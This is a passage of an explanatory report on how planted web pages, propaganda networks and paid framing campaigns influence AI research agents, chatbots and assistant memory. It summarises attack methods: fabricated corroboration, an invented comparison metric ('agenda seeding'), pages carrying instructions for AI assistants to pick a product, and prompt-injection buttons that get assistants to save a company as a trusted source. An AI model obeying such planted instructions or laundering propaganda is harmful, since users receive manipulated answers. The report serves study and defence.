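The transplant experiment suggests that planted material does most harm when it arrives before the plan, but *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it did most harm when it arrived late. The study gave research agents documents that supported a false conclusion, usually in the style of a scientific paper from a respected institution, and counted the reports that adopted the conclusion as their own. A single document raised the average share of such reports from 0% to 54.7%. The share was 40.5% when the agent received the material before it began its research, 44.2% when the material arrived during the research, and much higher when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

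The two studies measure different things. Zhu and colleagues test whether a single conclusion gets into the report, and late material has an advantage there because no later search can dilute it. Pan and colleagues measure how much of the report a narrative takes over, which favours early documents because one that arrives after the last search can't lead the system to new sub-questions.

This may also explain why adding more documents made little difference in Zhu and colleagues' test. Their documents all supported the same conclusion, while each document in FORGE added a new step.

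Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the agents' failure. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web access had all identified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models then ran the research agents and often adopted the documents' conclusions. They missed falsehoods when the misleading document was one among many, even though they had recognised them when checking was their only task.

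### Fabricated corroboration

In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and user comments about it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and test how much agreement among fake sources contributes to such results.

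Ten models could search a collection of about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. The false claim and the number of planted pages stayed the same, but the presentation became more convincing over three stages. At first the pages only asserted the claim. Next they worked it into ordinary guides and reviews. In the last stage they backed it with fake ratings, certificates, test reports and user feedback.

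When an agent saw a planted page, it recommended the invented brand in 43% of runs at the first stage, 48% at the second and 51% at the third, averaged over the ten models. Two models, Kimi-K3 and MiniMax-M3, did slightly better at the last stage than at the first. The agents' ability to recognise the evidence as unreliable changed more clearly, falling from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The agents found independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of the runs where they had seen a planted page. When Bi and colleagues warned them about manipulation, this rose to 17% and was equally high at all three stages. Recommendations of the brand still rose from 29% at the first stage to 39% at the last. The fake support apparently made the agents less willing to change their minds after checking. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar "verification inertia", in which research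 agents accept an attractive direct answer without consistently checking it against the underlying records.

Searching in several rounds still helped. For two of the models, Bi and colleagues compared an agent that could keep searching with one that received only the top results of a single search. The agent that kept searching recommended the invented brand less often, with or without the warning, although it was hardly better at recognising the bad evidence. Repeated searching can spread a planted frame, but it also brings in genuine pages about other products, and on a shopping question these may be enough to crowd out the invented brand.

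### A new standard of comparison

Genuine pages can outweigh a false claim only if they contradict it. Luo and colleagues tested an attack, which they call agenda seeding, that avoids contradiction by changing the standard of comparison. They invented five products in each of 20 categories, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes, so the models couldn't rely on anything they had learned about the products in training. Each product had fixed scores on four ordinary criteria. In each category, one product led on three of the four, so there was a right answer, but the attacker wanted the third-best product to win.

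The attacker used three web pages in one of three ways. In the GEO version, the pages praised the target as the best product overall. In the injection version, they also contained an instruction for AI assistants to choose it.

In agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that matched the usual recommendations and never mentioned the target. It added that most reviews overlook an important measurement, which Luo and colleagues had made up, such as the "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, stated that the target was far ahead on this measurement.

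The agent searched in three rounds, read the results and ranked the products. Each category had 18 ordinary pages in a fuller collection, while the target category had six in a sparse one.

| Attack | Target ranked first, fuller collection | Target ranked first, sparse collection | Best product ranked first, fuller collection | Best product ranked first, sparse collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
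| GEO | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| GEO and injection | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The experiment comprised 3,520 runs in total, but that number includes every variant and defence. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 runs.

In every run, the agents read the pages that praised the target, and they cited them in nearly every run, but they sided with the other pages, which favoured a different product. In the agenda-seeding runs, at least 96% of the reports mentioned the invented measurement. Nothing contradicted it, because the attacker had created a data void, a topic nobody else had written about, and filled it in advance.

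Models that mentioned the measurement did not always rely on it, and they differed widely in how often they put the target first. Qwen3.8-Flash did so in 22.5% of runs with the fuller collection and 47.5% with the sparse one, and Kimi-K3 did so in 30% with each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in only 2.5% and 7.5%, even though it mentioned the measurement in every report. It evidently treated the new criterion as one consideration among several. The averages of 16% and 28% therefore depend a good deal on which models Luo and colleagues included.

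The agent's planning contributed less than FORGE might lead one to expect. The agent searched for the invented measurement by name in 72% of runs with the fuller collection and 88% with the sparse one. But with the sparse collection, the first general search had already found the attacker's measurement pages in 82% of runs. When Luo and colleagues limited Qwen and DeepSeek to one round of searching in the fuller collection, the target's share of first places fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. Removing the buying guide instead lowered it to 10%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Planning probably strengthens the attack, but most of the effect comes from having the new standard among the evidence.

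It is difficult to defend against such a standard by checking whether sources agree. Luo and colleagues tried provenance tagging, which marks pages that the agent found by searching for a term only one site had used, but an attacker could get around it by planting a second site.

The test was artificial in ways that could favour the attacker. One language model wrote all the ordinary pages, and a simple keyword search ranked them. Even the fuller collection had only 18 ordinary pages per category, far fewer than exist for real robot vacuums. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, switching it on reduced recommendations of the invented brand from 48% to 38% for Kimi-K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B, so a reasoning model might be harder to mislead here too.

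On the other hand, an attacker may not need to invent anything. A manufacturer could use accurate pages to promote a real but minor criterion on which its product leads, much as the campaigns against wind turbines publicise real bird deaths. Luo and colleagues didn't test this version, which would be harder to expose because the measurement would be real.

### Commercial research products

It is unknown how often these attacks would mislead a commercial research agent. Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Research and found patterns broadly similar to those of the open agents. But they published nothing on the web, so their result shows how Gemini handles a misleading document, not whether it would find one. The makers of the Apollo-9 programme published their pages, and chatbots found them. However, their test concerned short shopping answers about a product that had no honest pages about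 it, which is about the easiest case for an attacker.

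## Have political campaigns slanted AI answers?

Governments have the same motive as manufacturers for influencing AI answers, and often more money. The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. Its operators published about 3.6 million articles aimed at 49 countries in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. They write almost none of these articles themselves, and instead republish falsehoods from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and other propaganda outlets, as Sadeghi (2025) explains in *AI and Data Voids*.

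The sites have very few human readers. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that some get only about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, Russia's state-controlled international news channel. Many researchers therefore suspect that the operators are writing for AI systems. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with material in the hope that AI models will be trained on it or retrieve it. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

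His remark is good evidence of intent but not of success, because people who run such campaigns have reason to exaggerate their influence when raising money for the next one.

### Two audits in the spring of 2025

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three versions, which produced 450 answers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of the answers. They debunked the claims in 48.22%, sometimes while citing the network's pages, and the remaining 18% were inconclusive.

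Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result seven weeks later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network.

Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim also cited the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the citations of the network came from Copilot. So a citation of the network was a poor sign that an answer supported a false claim. Most of the 21 answers didn't mention the network. They may have relied on other sites with the same story, or the model may have made something up.

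Some of the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting its claims could still mislead users. About two-thirds warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation campaigns, but a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one of the 30 told the user that the cited site itself was a source of disinformation. Someone who reads that reports conflict about an invented event may well think it is as likely as not to have happened. The 5% figure does not include these answers.

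Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its coding rules. They also object that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it mixed claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. NewsGuard did report debunked claims separately, but without the coding rules outsiders can't check how it decided whether a chatbot had repeated a claim or debunked it.

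The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and the chatbots gave 160 answers to them, 32 per question. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among these, the rate would be 13%, far below the third that NewsGuard found. NewsGuard also tested smaller products, such as You.com and Mistral's chatbot, which may have done worse. And the companies had had seven weeks to react to the audit, which was widely reported.

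The 5% figure is uncertain because 32 answers to the same question are far from independent. A different set of 13 questions might have given a very different figure. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

### Data voids, found or made

They attribute the citations to data voids, meaning that a chatbot cites the Pravda network because it finds nothing better. Their three questions about well-known false claims, which the press had debunked many times, produced no citations of the network in 96 answers. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, produced 20 in 160. They argue that if grooming worked, the citations would appear across all kinds of questions.

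That argument counts against a strong form of grooming, in which the flood of articles changes what a model has learned about Ukraine in general. It is weaker against grooming through retrieval, because a propagandist who fills the web with articles would expect to reach chatbots first on subjects nobody else has written about. Both explanations therefore predict the same pattern.

Propagandists can also create the void by inventing a story. In January 2025, after a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. Until then, Sadeghi writes, the only person online with that name was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so anyone who searched for the pilot found little besides the false story.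 Several chatbots repeated it as fact.

This is the same trick as the invented measurement in Luo and colleagues' shopping experiment. It can also work with a real person's name. Another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread stories that President Zelensky had used stolen Western aid to buy a Tuscan villa and a superyacht called *My Legacy*. Before the stories appeared, nobody had a reason to write that he hadn't bought them.

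The evidence from these audits therefore fits data voids better than general corruption of the models. It doesn't clear the network's operators, though, since some voids may be artificial, as Alyukov and colleagues concede.

### Has the material reached the training data?

Grooming could also work through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly release has roughly 2 billion items, so even if one contained all 40,000 articles, they would make up about one item in 50,000. Their share could be much larger on a narrow subject that few other sites cover.

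It is unknown whether any model has learned from the network's material. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. This model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so DFRLab had to use older propaganda.

The results varied widely. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive's copies of pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China websites, were mostly empty because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load the text.

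DFRLab's tests don't establish its conclusion that the network's articles will almost certainly skew future answers. Meta and other companies filter what they take from the archive, as the Doppelgänger result suggests, and a model that can reproduce a propaganda article may also have learned from other pages that the article is false.

Political campaigns can also influence AI answers less directly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors used the network's sites as sources. These citations can bring reports from sanctioned Russian outlets into Wikipedia without naming the outlets, and AI systems both train on Wikipedia and often cite it.

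### The July 2026 test

A newer comparison is more favourable to chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one asking whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States, all with web access.

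NPR checked whether each answer opened by correcting the claim, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and the rest counted as muddled. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise.

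The muddled answers show why a strict standard makes sense. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

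NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search results, which the earlier audits had not done. This comparison counted only complete failures to challenge a claim. Chatbots failed less often than the first page of search links, while the AI summaries above those links failed more often than the links did. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the claims, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing's result is based on few answers because it showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

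A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with several false articles and one piece of general background could pass. Because this standard was generous to links, the chatbots' advantage is more impressive and the summaries' poor results are somewhat less damning.

Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers had given useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar point. They are right that this test can't show how often users encounter propaganda, since that depends on what people ask. But all 15 stories had spread on social media, and someone who has just seen one there might well ask a chatbot why it happened.

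Microsoft replied that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The questions with failed answers that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, and Google has also updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same questions would now show an improvement even if the systems were no better at handling new falsehoods.

### Repeating, citing and failing to challenge

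Other audits have produced figures from 11% to 57%, mostly because they measured different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), counted citations of Russian state sources in answers about the war in Ukraine. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, counted citations of media aligned with several governments. NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested how Chinese and Western chatbots handle pro-China falsehoods.

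| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeats a false claim from the Pravda network | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| | Cites the Pravda network | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| FDD | Cites state-aligned media, including Al Jazeera | 57% |
| NPR | Does not fully debunk a false claim | About 25% |
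| Lin and Blachez | Fails to debunk a pro-China claim, Western chatbots | 24% |
| | The same, Chinese chatbots | 53% |

A chatbot can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it. Lin and Blachez attribute most of the difference between Chinese and Western chatbots to the Chinese ones often refusing to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Such a refusal serves censorship by leaving the user uninformed, but it doesn't lead the user to believe the false claim.

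A chatbot can cite a Russian source without repeating its claims. An answer about Russia's position may have to cite the Russian government, and an answer that refutes RT may link to it. The wording of the question also matters. In the ISD study, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered 300 questions in five languages. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% where the question leaned towards Russia and 24% where it demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. One question in the last group asked for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. A chatbot that cites a Russian source in reply is doing roughly what the user asked, which is a different fault from misleading someone who wanted to know what happened.

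Only two links in the ISD study led to the Pravda network. Most of the Russian material came from better-known state outlets or from other sites that had reposted it. An RT article, for instance, appeared in ChatGPT's answers in three languages through an obscure Azerbaijani website. Pravda's millions of articles seem to have had very little effect on answers to ordinary questions about the war in major European languages.

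The FDD figure of 57% depends mainly on classifying Al Jazeera as state-aligned. FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 180 questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each with a request to cite sources. It considers Al Jazeera state-aligned because Qatar's government pays for most of it and the ruling family runs it, but counts the BBC, which also receives public money, as independent. By FDD's count, Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 52% of all questions. A reader who considers Al Jazeera a legitimate news source with a point of view would get a much lower figure.

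FDD found more of the Pravda network than ISD had. Answers to 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine cited the network or TASS, the Russian state news agency. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited the Pravda network, which didn't appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question. ISD didn't test Claude, which gets its search results from Brave. The search engine a chatbot uses may therefore matter as much as the model.

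There is also some evidence that Claude's wrong answers tend to draw on unreliable sources. NPR found state-aligned sources more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim. In an audit with prompts worded like those of typical users, NewsGuard found that Claude repeated 15% of the pro-Kremlin falsehoods and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. The sources may have misled Claude, but obscure claims also tend to have more propaganda and fewer corrections written about them, so the subject could explain some of the link.

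Even repeated audits by one organisation don't show a clear trend. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, for a slightly different set of products. The products also change without notice. Lawfare reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86% in August 2026, to about 0.5%, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. NewsGuard sells AI companies data for blocking false claims and unreliable sites, so it has a financial interest in the problem, but it also has a large collection of documented falsehoods that few others have.

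### Slant without a campaign

Political slant can arise without planted pages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers at the University of Oregon, Purdue University and elsewhere asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English, and got more positive answers in Chinese. They found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and they think China's control over its media has given it some influence over what models write in Chinese. NewsGuard similarly found that leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

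A censor in this position doesn't have to publish more than its critics, because critical articles never appear. The model learns from or retrieves what remains. In the terms of the earlier sections, the censor selects from a divided record long before any AI system reads it.

Small languages can have the same problem even without censorship. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, all of which have plenty of reliable news.

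The press in free countries also contributes to the imbalance by blocking AI systems from retrieving its articles. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations software firm, which found that 71% of major news sites did so. State media leave everything open because they want readers more than subscribers. Al Jazeera alone offers more than a million free articles.

Before the 2026 American midterm elections, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed because of bias or sources alone. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

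A failure rate of 90% depends as much on the standard as on the chatbots, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about that standard. Finding a political lean also doesn't establish its cause, which could be the model's training, the company's instructions, pages that happened to rank well or pages that someone planted.

### Contracts for framing

One government has put in writing that it wants to influence AI answers. In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 election campaign. The contract is public because American law requires agents of foreign governments to register. Under it, the firm is to produce websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Israel will judge the firm partly by how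 far it shifts its audience's sentiment.

The original contract, worth $6 million according to Responsible Statecraft, was mainly for videos and posts aimed at young people. By July 2026, Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) put the contract at $46.5 million. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) lists the advertising group Havas Media Network as its client, so the money and instructions pass through a middleman.

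Clock Tower X has set up at least 11 websites, each with its own name and subject, such as law, culture, the economy or fact-checking. They look independent at first glance, but each carries a notice that the firm runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. The notice may meet legal requirements and inform a careful visitor. But the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, and an AI search system that reads a snippet or summarises a page may leave the notice out.

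Parscale told the *Washington Examiner* that the work is transparent and corrects false claims by Iran. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew helps Parscale, says that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim is to make one's facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. That is a reasonable description of generative engine optimisation, but it doesn't explain why one client needs 11 apparently separate voices.

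*124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises a *Guardian* investigation into a second, less open operation, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Between 6 and 14 August 2026, the institute's website published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words, nearly all under headings phrased like questions to a chatbot. The institute names no researchers, gives no address and apparently has no legal existence. Piro, a New York media company, registered the site with the US Justice Department as material distributed for the Israeli government.

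The reports are written in a neutral tone and cite the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International. According to the *Guardian*, their slant comes from the framing. When they mention human rights organisations' accusations of genocide or apartheid against Israel, they repeatedly add that no court has issued a final verdict. The newspaper found this statement in 20 reports. It can be accurate and still change the standard from what the evidence supports to what a court has ruled. Fifty-five reports label casualty or aid figures as coming from "a party to the events", whether the figures are Israeli or Palestinian. One 2022 study of antisemitic comments on Facebook appears 454 times across 88 reports, so a system that retrieved five of those reports might count the study as five separate sources.

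The false-claim audits would hardly detect any of this, because they check answers only for stories that fact-checkers have already refuted. The Hanover reports could change which facts an answer about Gaza includes, and in what order, without lowering any chatbot's audit score. Measuring that effect would require applying the counterfactual test to the stance and framing of many answers.

The public evidence on whether the Israeli campaign works is thin and contradictory. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but declined to provide data (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). When Axios asked ChatGPT a question using language from one of the campaign's sites, the answer cited none of them. The *Washington Examiner* couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. But the Quincy Institute reports that disinformation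 experts who reviewed the news site Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training data believe the campaign is working.

These findings may all be correct. Axios and the *Examiner* made their attempts in the spring, when most of the sites were a few months old. Asking only a handful of questions can also easily miss an effect on the answers to other questions. None of these reports measures whether answers became more favourable to Israel.

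The absence of similar contracts for other countries is only weak evidence that they don't run such campaigns. Russia doesn't register its propaganda sites in Washington, so the documents show much more about Israel's campaign than about its rivals' campaigns.

### Filling the voids

If chatbots repeat propaganda mainly on topics where they find no other sources, publishing reliable material on those topics should help. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with reputable news organisations to fill these data voids in advance, and warn users and connected AI systems when a query falls into one. They also suggest more funding for journalism and research on neglected subjects.

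Some evidence suggests that this would help. NPR reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Sometimes a single page is enough. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who advises users to make a chatbot recheck its evidence, has seen a chatbot find the only existing refutation of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

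An AI search system can find a page debunking a false story among thousands of bad ones, so fact-checkers don't have to match the Pravda network's 10,000 articles a day. But they can't debunk a story until they know about it. They couldn't have written about the Danish pilot, for example, before Russian media invented him. Chatbots may answer many questions about a false story in the days before a correction appears. Blocking the network's sites doesn't replace fact-checking, because the same stories return through other outlets.

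A correction also helps only if the AI system can read it. If a newspaper refutes a story behind a paywall or blocks AI crawlers, the refutation reaches its own readers but doesn't fill the void for people who ask a chatbot. Filling voids may therefore depend on AI companies paying for access, or on public broadcasters and others who can afford to publish for free.

The remedy works better against invented events than against planted framing. Plenty of reliable pages about Gaza already exist, and a fact-checker can't refute the statement that a court has yet to rule. Pages that set out the evidence the framing omits could help, and there are already many of them. Whether they influence the answer depends on which ones the system retrieves and how it weighs them.

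## How long does a planted frame last?

A company that plants pages about its weedkiller may later delete them, or a search engine may demote them. By then the text may have spread to other sites, reference works, an assistant's saved notes about its user, AI-written pages and the training data of later models. Planted material lasts longer in some of these places than in others, and in some of them researchers have tracked it for only a few days.

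### The page and the search index

Deleting a page doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* describes an experiment in which researchers at Fudan University published 27 articles on nine public platforms and questioned ten AI search systems about them every day. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion. Eight of the ten systems cited the articles on the invented concept within a week.

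After the measurements on day 11, the researchers deleted all the articles they had planted. Citations of the opinion articles had stopped by day 12. But Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept on day 15, and several other systems produced a few such citations. The researchers suspect that the systems were using cached pages or an outdated search index. They stopped measuring on day 15, so they know only that Doubao kept citing the deleted articles for at least four days.

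AI search engines can also come to cite a page less often while it stays online. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected daily answers to 651 questions about American home internet over 90 days. They measured how much more often an engine cited some pages than others on the same website, and how much of this pattern persisted. After two weeks, the new pattern still shared 40% of its variation with the earlier one for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%.

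If the decline between those two points was steady, the shared part halved about every five weeks for ChatGPT and every eleven or twelve for Gemini. These figures aren't the half-life of a page, because a page can lose its lead and still appear occasionally. The study also used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, and the consumer products may behave differently. Still, someone who planted a page in July couldn't count on the same number of citations in September. Chen and Koudas attribute the drift to the engines writing new searches for every answer.

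Sometimes an AI system drops a whole site at once, as when ChatGPT almost stopped citing Reddit in August 2026. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), most of the drop came between 7 and 14 August. That week, planted Reddit comments mostly stopped reaching ChatGPT's answers, even if no moderator had found them. Another change to the system could reverse this.

### Copies on other sites

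Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's websites in March 2025. It then began to use the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, as sources, according to NewsGuard findings reported by The Decoder.

Copies make planted material much harder to remove. Suppose a sponsor puts one argument on five sites, and each copy has a 30% chance of still being available after a year. If the copies disappear independently of each other, the chance that at least one survives is

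1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%.

In practice, a platform that discovers a campaign may delete several copies together, which lowers the figure.

New copies are also cheap. The Fudan researchers paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated details that existed only in the planted text. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't establish a success rate. But Doubao went on citing deleted pages for four days, so a sponsor might be able to replace a deleted page before Doubao stops citing it.

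### Reference works

A claim can also outlast its source if a more reputable one repeats it. In citation laundering, a reputable work cites a poor source, and later writers cite the reputable work, so their readers don't see where the claim came from.

In March 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to Pravda network sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian-language pages 580 and English-language pages 133. Not all of these links carry Russian framing. Some of the Ukrainian-language pages gave detailed accounts of Russian military losses, and an editor might have cited a pro-Kremlin site there because it was convenient. The count doesn't show how long a link stayed up before an editor removed it, or whether any chatbot took a claim from one of these pages.

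The same investigation found 153 Community Notes that referred to the network. Users of the social media platform X write these notes to add context to misleading posts. Most cited the network's sites to debunk a story or point out its Russian origin, though some used the sites to support pro-Kremlin claims. Counting links therefore overstates how far the network's version of events has spread.

An invented disease shows laundering more clearly. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about "bixonimania" appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints (papers without peer review) on 26 April and 6 May. The researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström had planted them as a test, listing a fictional lead author and thanking a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". Chatbots soon described the disease as real. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some did so even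 when users asked only about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* then cited the preprints. The newsletter aicentral reports that the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* asked about it, and that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who don't check the references AI tools compile for them. The Slop, a small news site, dates the retraction to 30 March 2026, nearly two years after the first preprint. Anyone who read the paper before then saw the disease in a real journal, and the retraction doesn't remove anything they wrote as a result.

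In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a claim about her own team at Stanford. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model, originally stated that the team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says the claim was false and that a writer had put it into the congressional record through 68 pages of written testimony. A statement in the record looks official even though Congress doesn't check the testimony it receives.

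### An assistant's saved memory

Many assistants save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. If planted text gets into these notes, it can affect answers after the original page is gone. In the known cases, planted text has entered the notes mostly through prompt injection, because the page or link has to make the assistant save something.

Microsoft (2026) found real attempts to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Each button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction, it could affect which sources it chose for every later question in the field. All the senders were real businesses,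 including health and finance sites.

Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many notes the assistants saved. It says only that persistence varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Laboratory tests show that a false claim planted in a document can affect later conversations if the assistant saves it to memory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, gave assistants documents with hidden instructions to store a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. GPT-5.5 stored the fact in up to 99.8% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of 200 cases in one part of the test, so this step depends heavily on the model. The researchers then started a new conversation without the document. Counting all the steps from planting to use, the false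 memory shaped the assistant's behaviour in 41% to 74% of the conversational tests where a separate program managed the memory.

That experiment covers one later conversation. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems, following a planted instruction through sequences of up to 60 work sessions, including the one in which the agent first read it. They distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original note, from propagation, where it retrieves a new note that also contains the planted instruction. An agent that follows the instruction may record what it did, and the record then looks like an established habit.

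In the basic test, 18% to 40% of the sessions in which planted material came up involved such new notes, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the planted text to each system, the range was 37% to 63%. A user who finds and deletes the original note may therefore leave behind the new notes derived from it.

With four of the five memory systems, the agent followed the instruction less often as sessions went by. The exception was Letta, which keeps some notes permanently in view. With Letta, the agent still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

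Ordinary use weakened the attack much more. When the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. Letta retrieved the planted text in 56% of later sessions without this history and in 8% with it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the existing notes influenced what the system promoted to its permanent section. The attack may therefore have less effect on someone who has used an assistant for a year than on someone who began last week.

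These tests measure duration in sessions, and 60 sessions could take a few days or several months. They also plant instructions or false preferences. No one has tested whether an assistant would save a frame from an ordinary article, for example by noting that its user's lawn has a soil problem.

### AI-written pages

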